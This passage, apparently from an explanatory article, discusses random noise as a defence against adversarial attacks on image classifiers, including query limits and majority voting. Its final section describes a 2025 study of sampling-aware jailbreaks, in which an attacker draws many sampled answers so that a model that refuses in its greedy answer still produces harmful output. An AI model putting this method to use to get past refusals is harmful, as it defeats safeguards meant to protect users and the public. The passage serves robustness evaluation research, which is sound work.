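| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
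| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 91% |

The defence made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find but did not remove them. Finding no adversarial examples would be weaker evidence, because six directions are a tiny fraction of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

### When noise still helps

Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders query attacks, and a strict limit on queries makes randomness more useful. *CREDIT* (2026), another paper on preventing model copying, points out that an attacker who has $q$ queries and submits each input $m$ times can test only $q/m$ different inputs. With 1,000 queries and 25 repeats per input, the Square attack could test only 40 candidates.

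Noise can also strengthen other defences. Qin and colleagues added it to adversarially trained networks and tested them against attacks with tuned repeats and step sizes, allowing 10,000 queries per image. The noise reduced the Square attack's success rate from 50.1% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.1% to 61.4% on ImageNet, and lowered clean accuracy by about two and three percentage points, respectively.

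The persistent attacker is less of a threat if each prediction already combines many draws. Suppose an attacked image has two possible labels, and the system takes the majority over 101 random draws:

| Chance that one draw is right | Chance that one vote is wrong | Chance of at least one wrong vote in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 16% | 97% |
| 60% | 2% | 34% |
| 70% | 0.001% | Below 0.1% |

Only images close to a tie remain at risk. A BNN that averages 100 weight draws benefits similarly, but a randomised ensemble that predicts with one model doesn't.

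But averaging helps the query attacker, because a system that averages 100 draws per answer saves the attacker from repeating each query 100 times. This is why Qin and colleagues object to majority votes as a defence against query attacks. A defender who adds noise to the input or the weights therefore has to choose between hindering the query attacker and the persistent one. Logit scaling avoids this conflict because it randomises the scores without changing the label.

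### Sampled text from language models

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Evaluators often test only the greedy answer, which takes the most likely word each time. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overstates robustness, because a model that refuses in its greedy answer may still produce a harmful answer in some samples. The paper studies how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and sampling answers. One step of improvement took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as one sampled answer, depending on the attack. Shifting computation towards sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total, or matched the old success rate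 with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. In one comparison, with one sample per request, an attack succeeded on 20% of test requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 samples, it succeeded on 87% and 79%. If every request had the same independent 20% chance per sample, 50 samples would succeed almost every time, so some requests must have a much lower chance than others. More samples also increase the risk of a false alarm, because an attack counts as successful if the judge flags even one answer. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would report a success in 39% of sets of 50 harmless answers, if its errors were independent. Beyer and colleagues therefore chose an automated judge designed to give few false alarms and checked some of its decisions against human labels.
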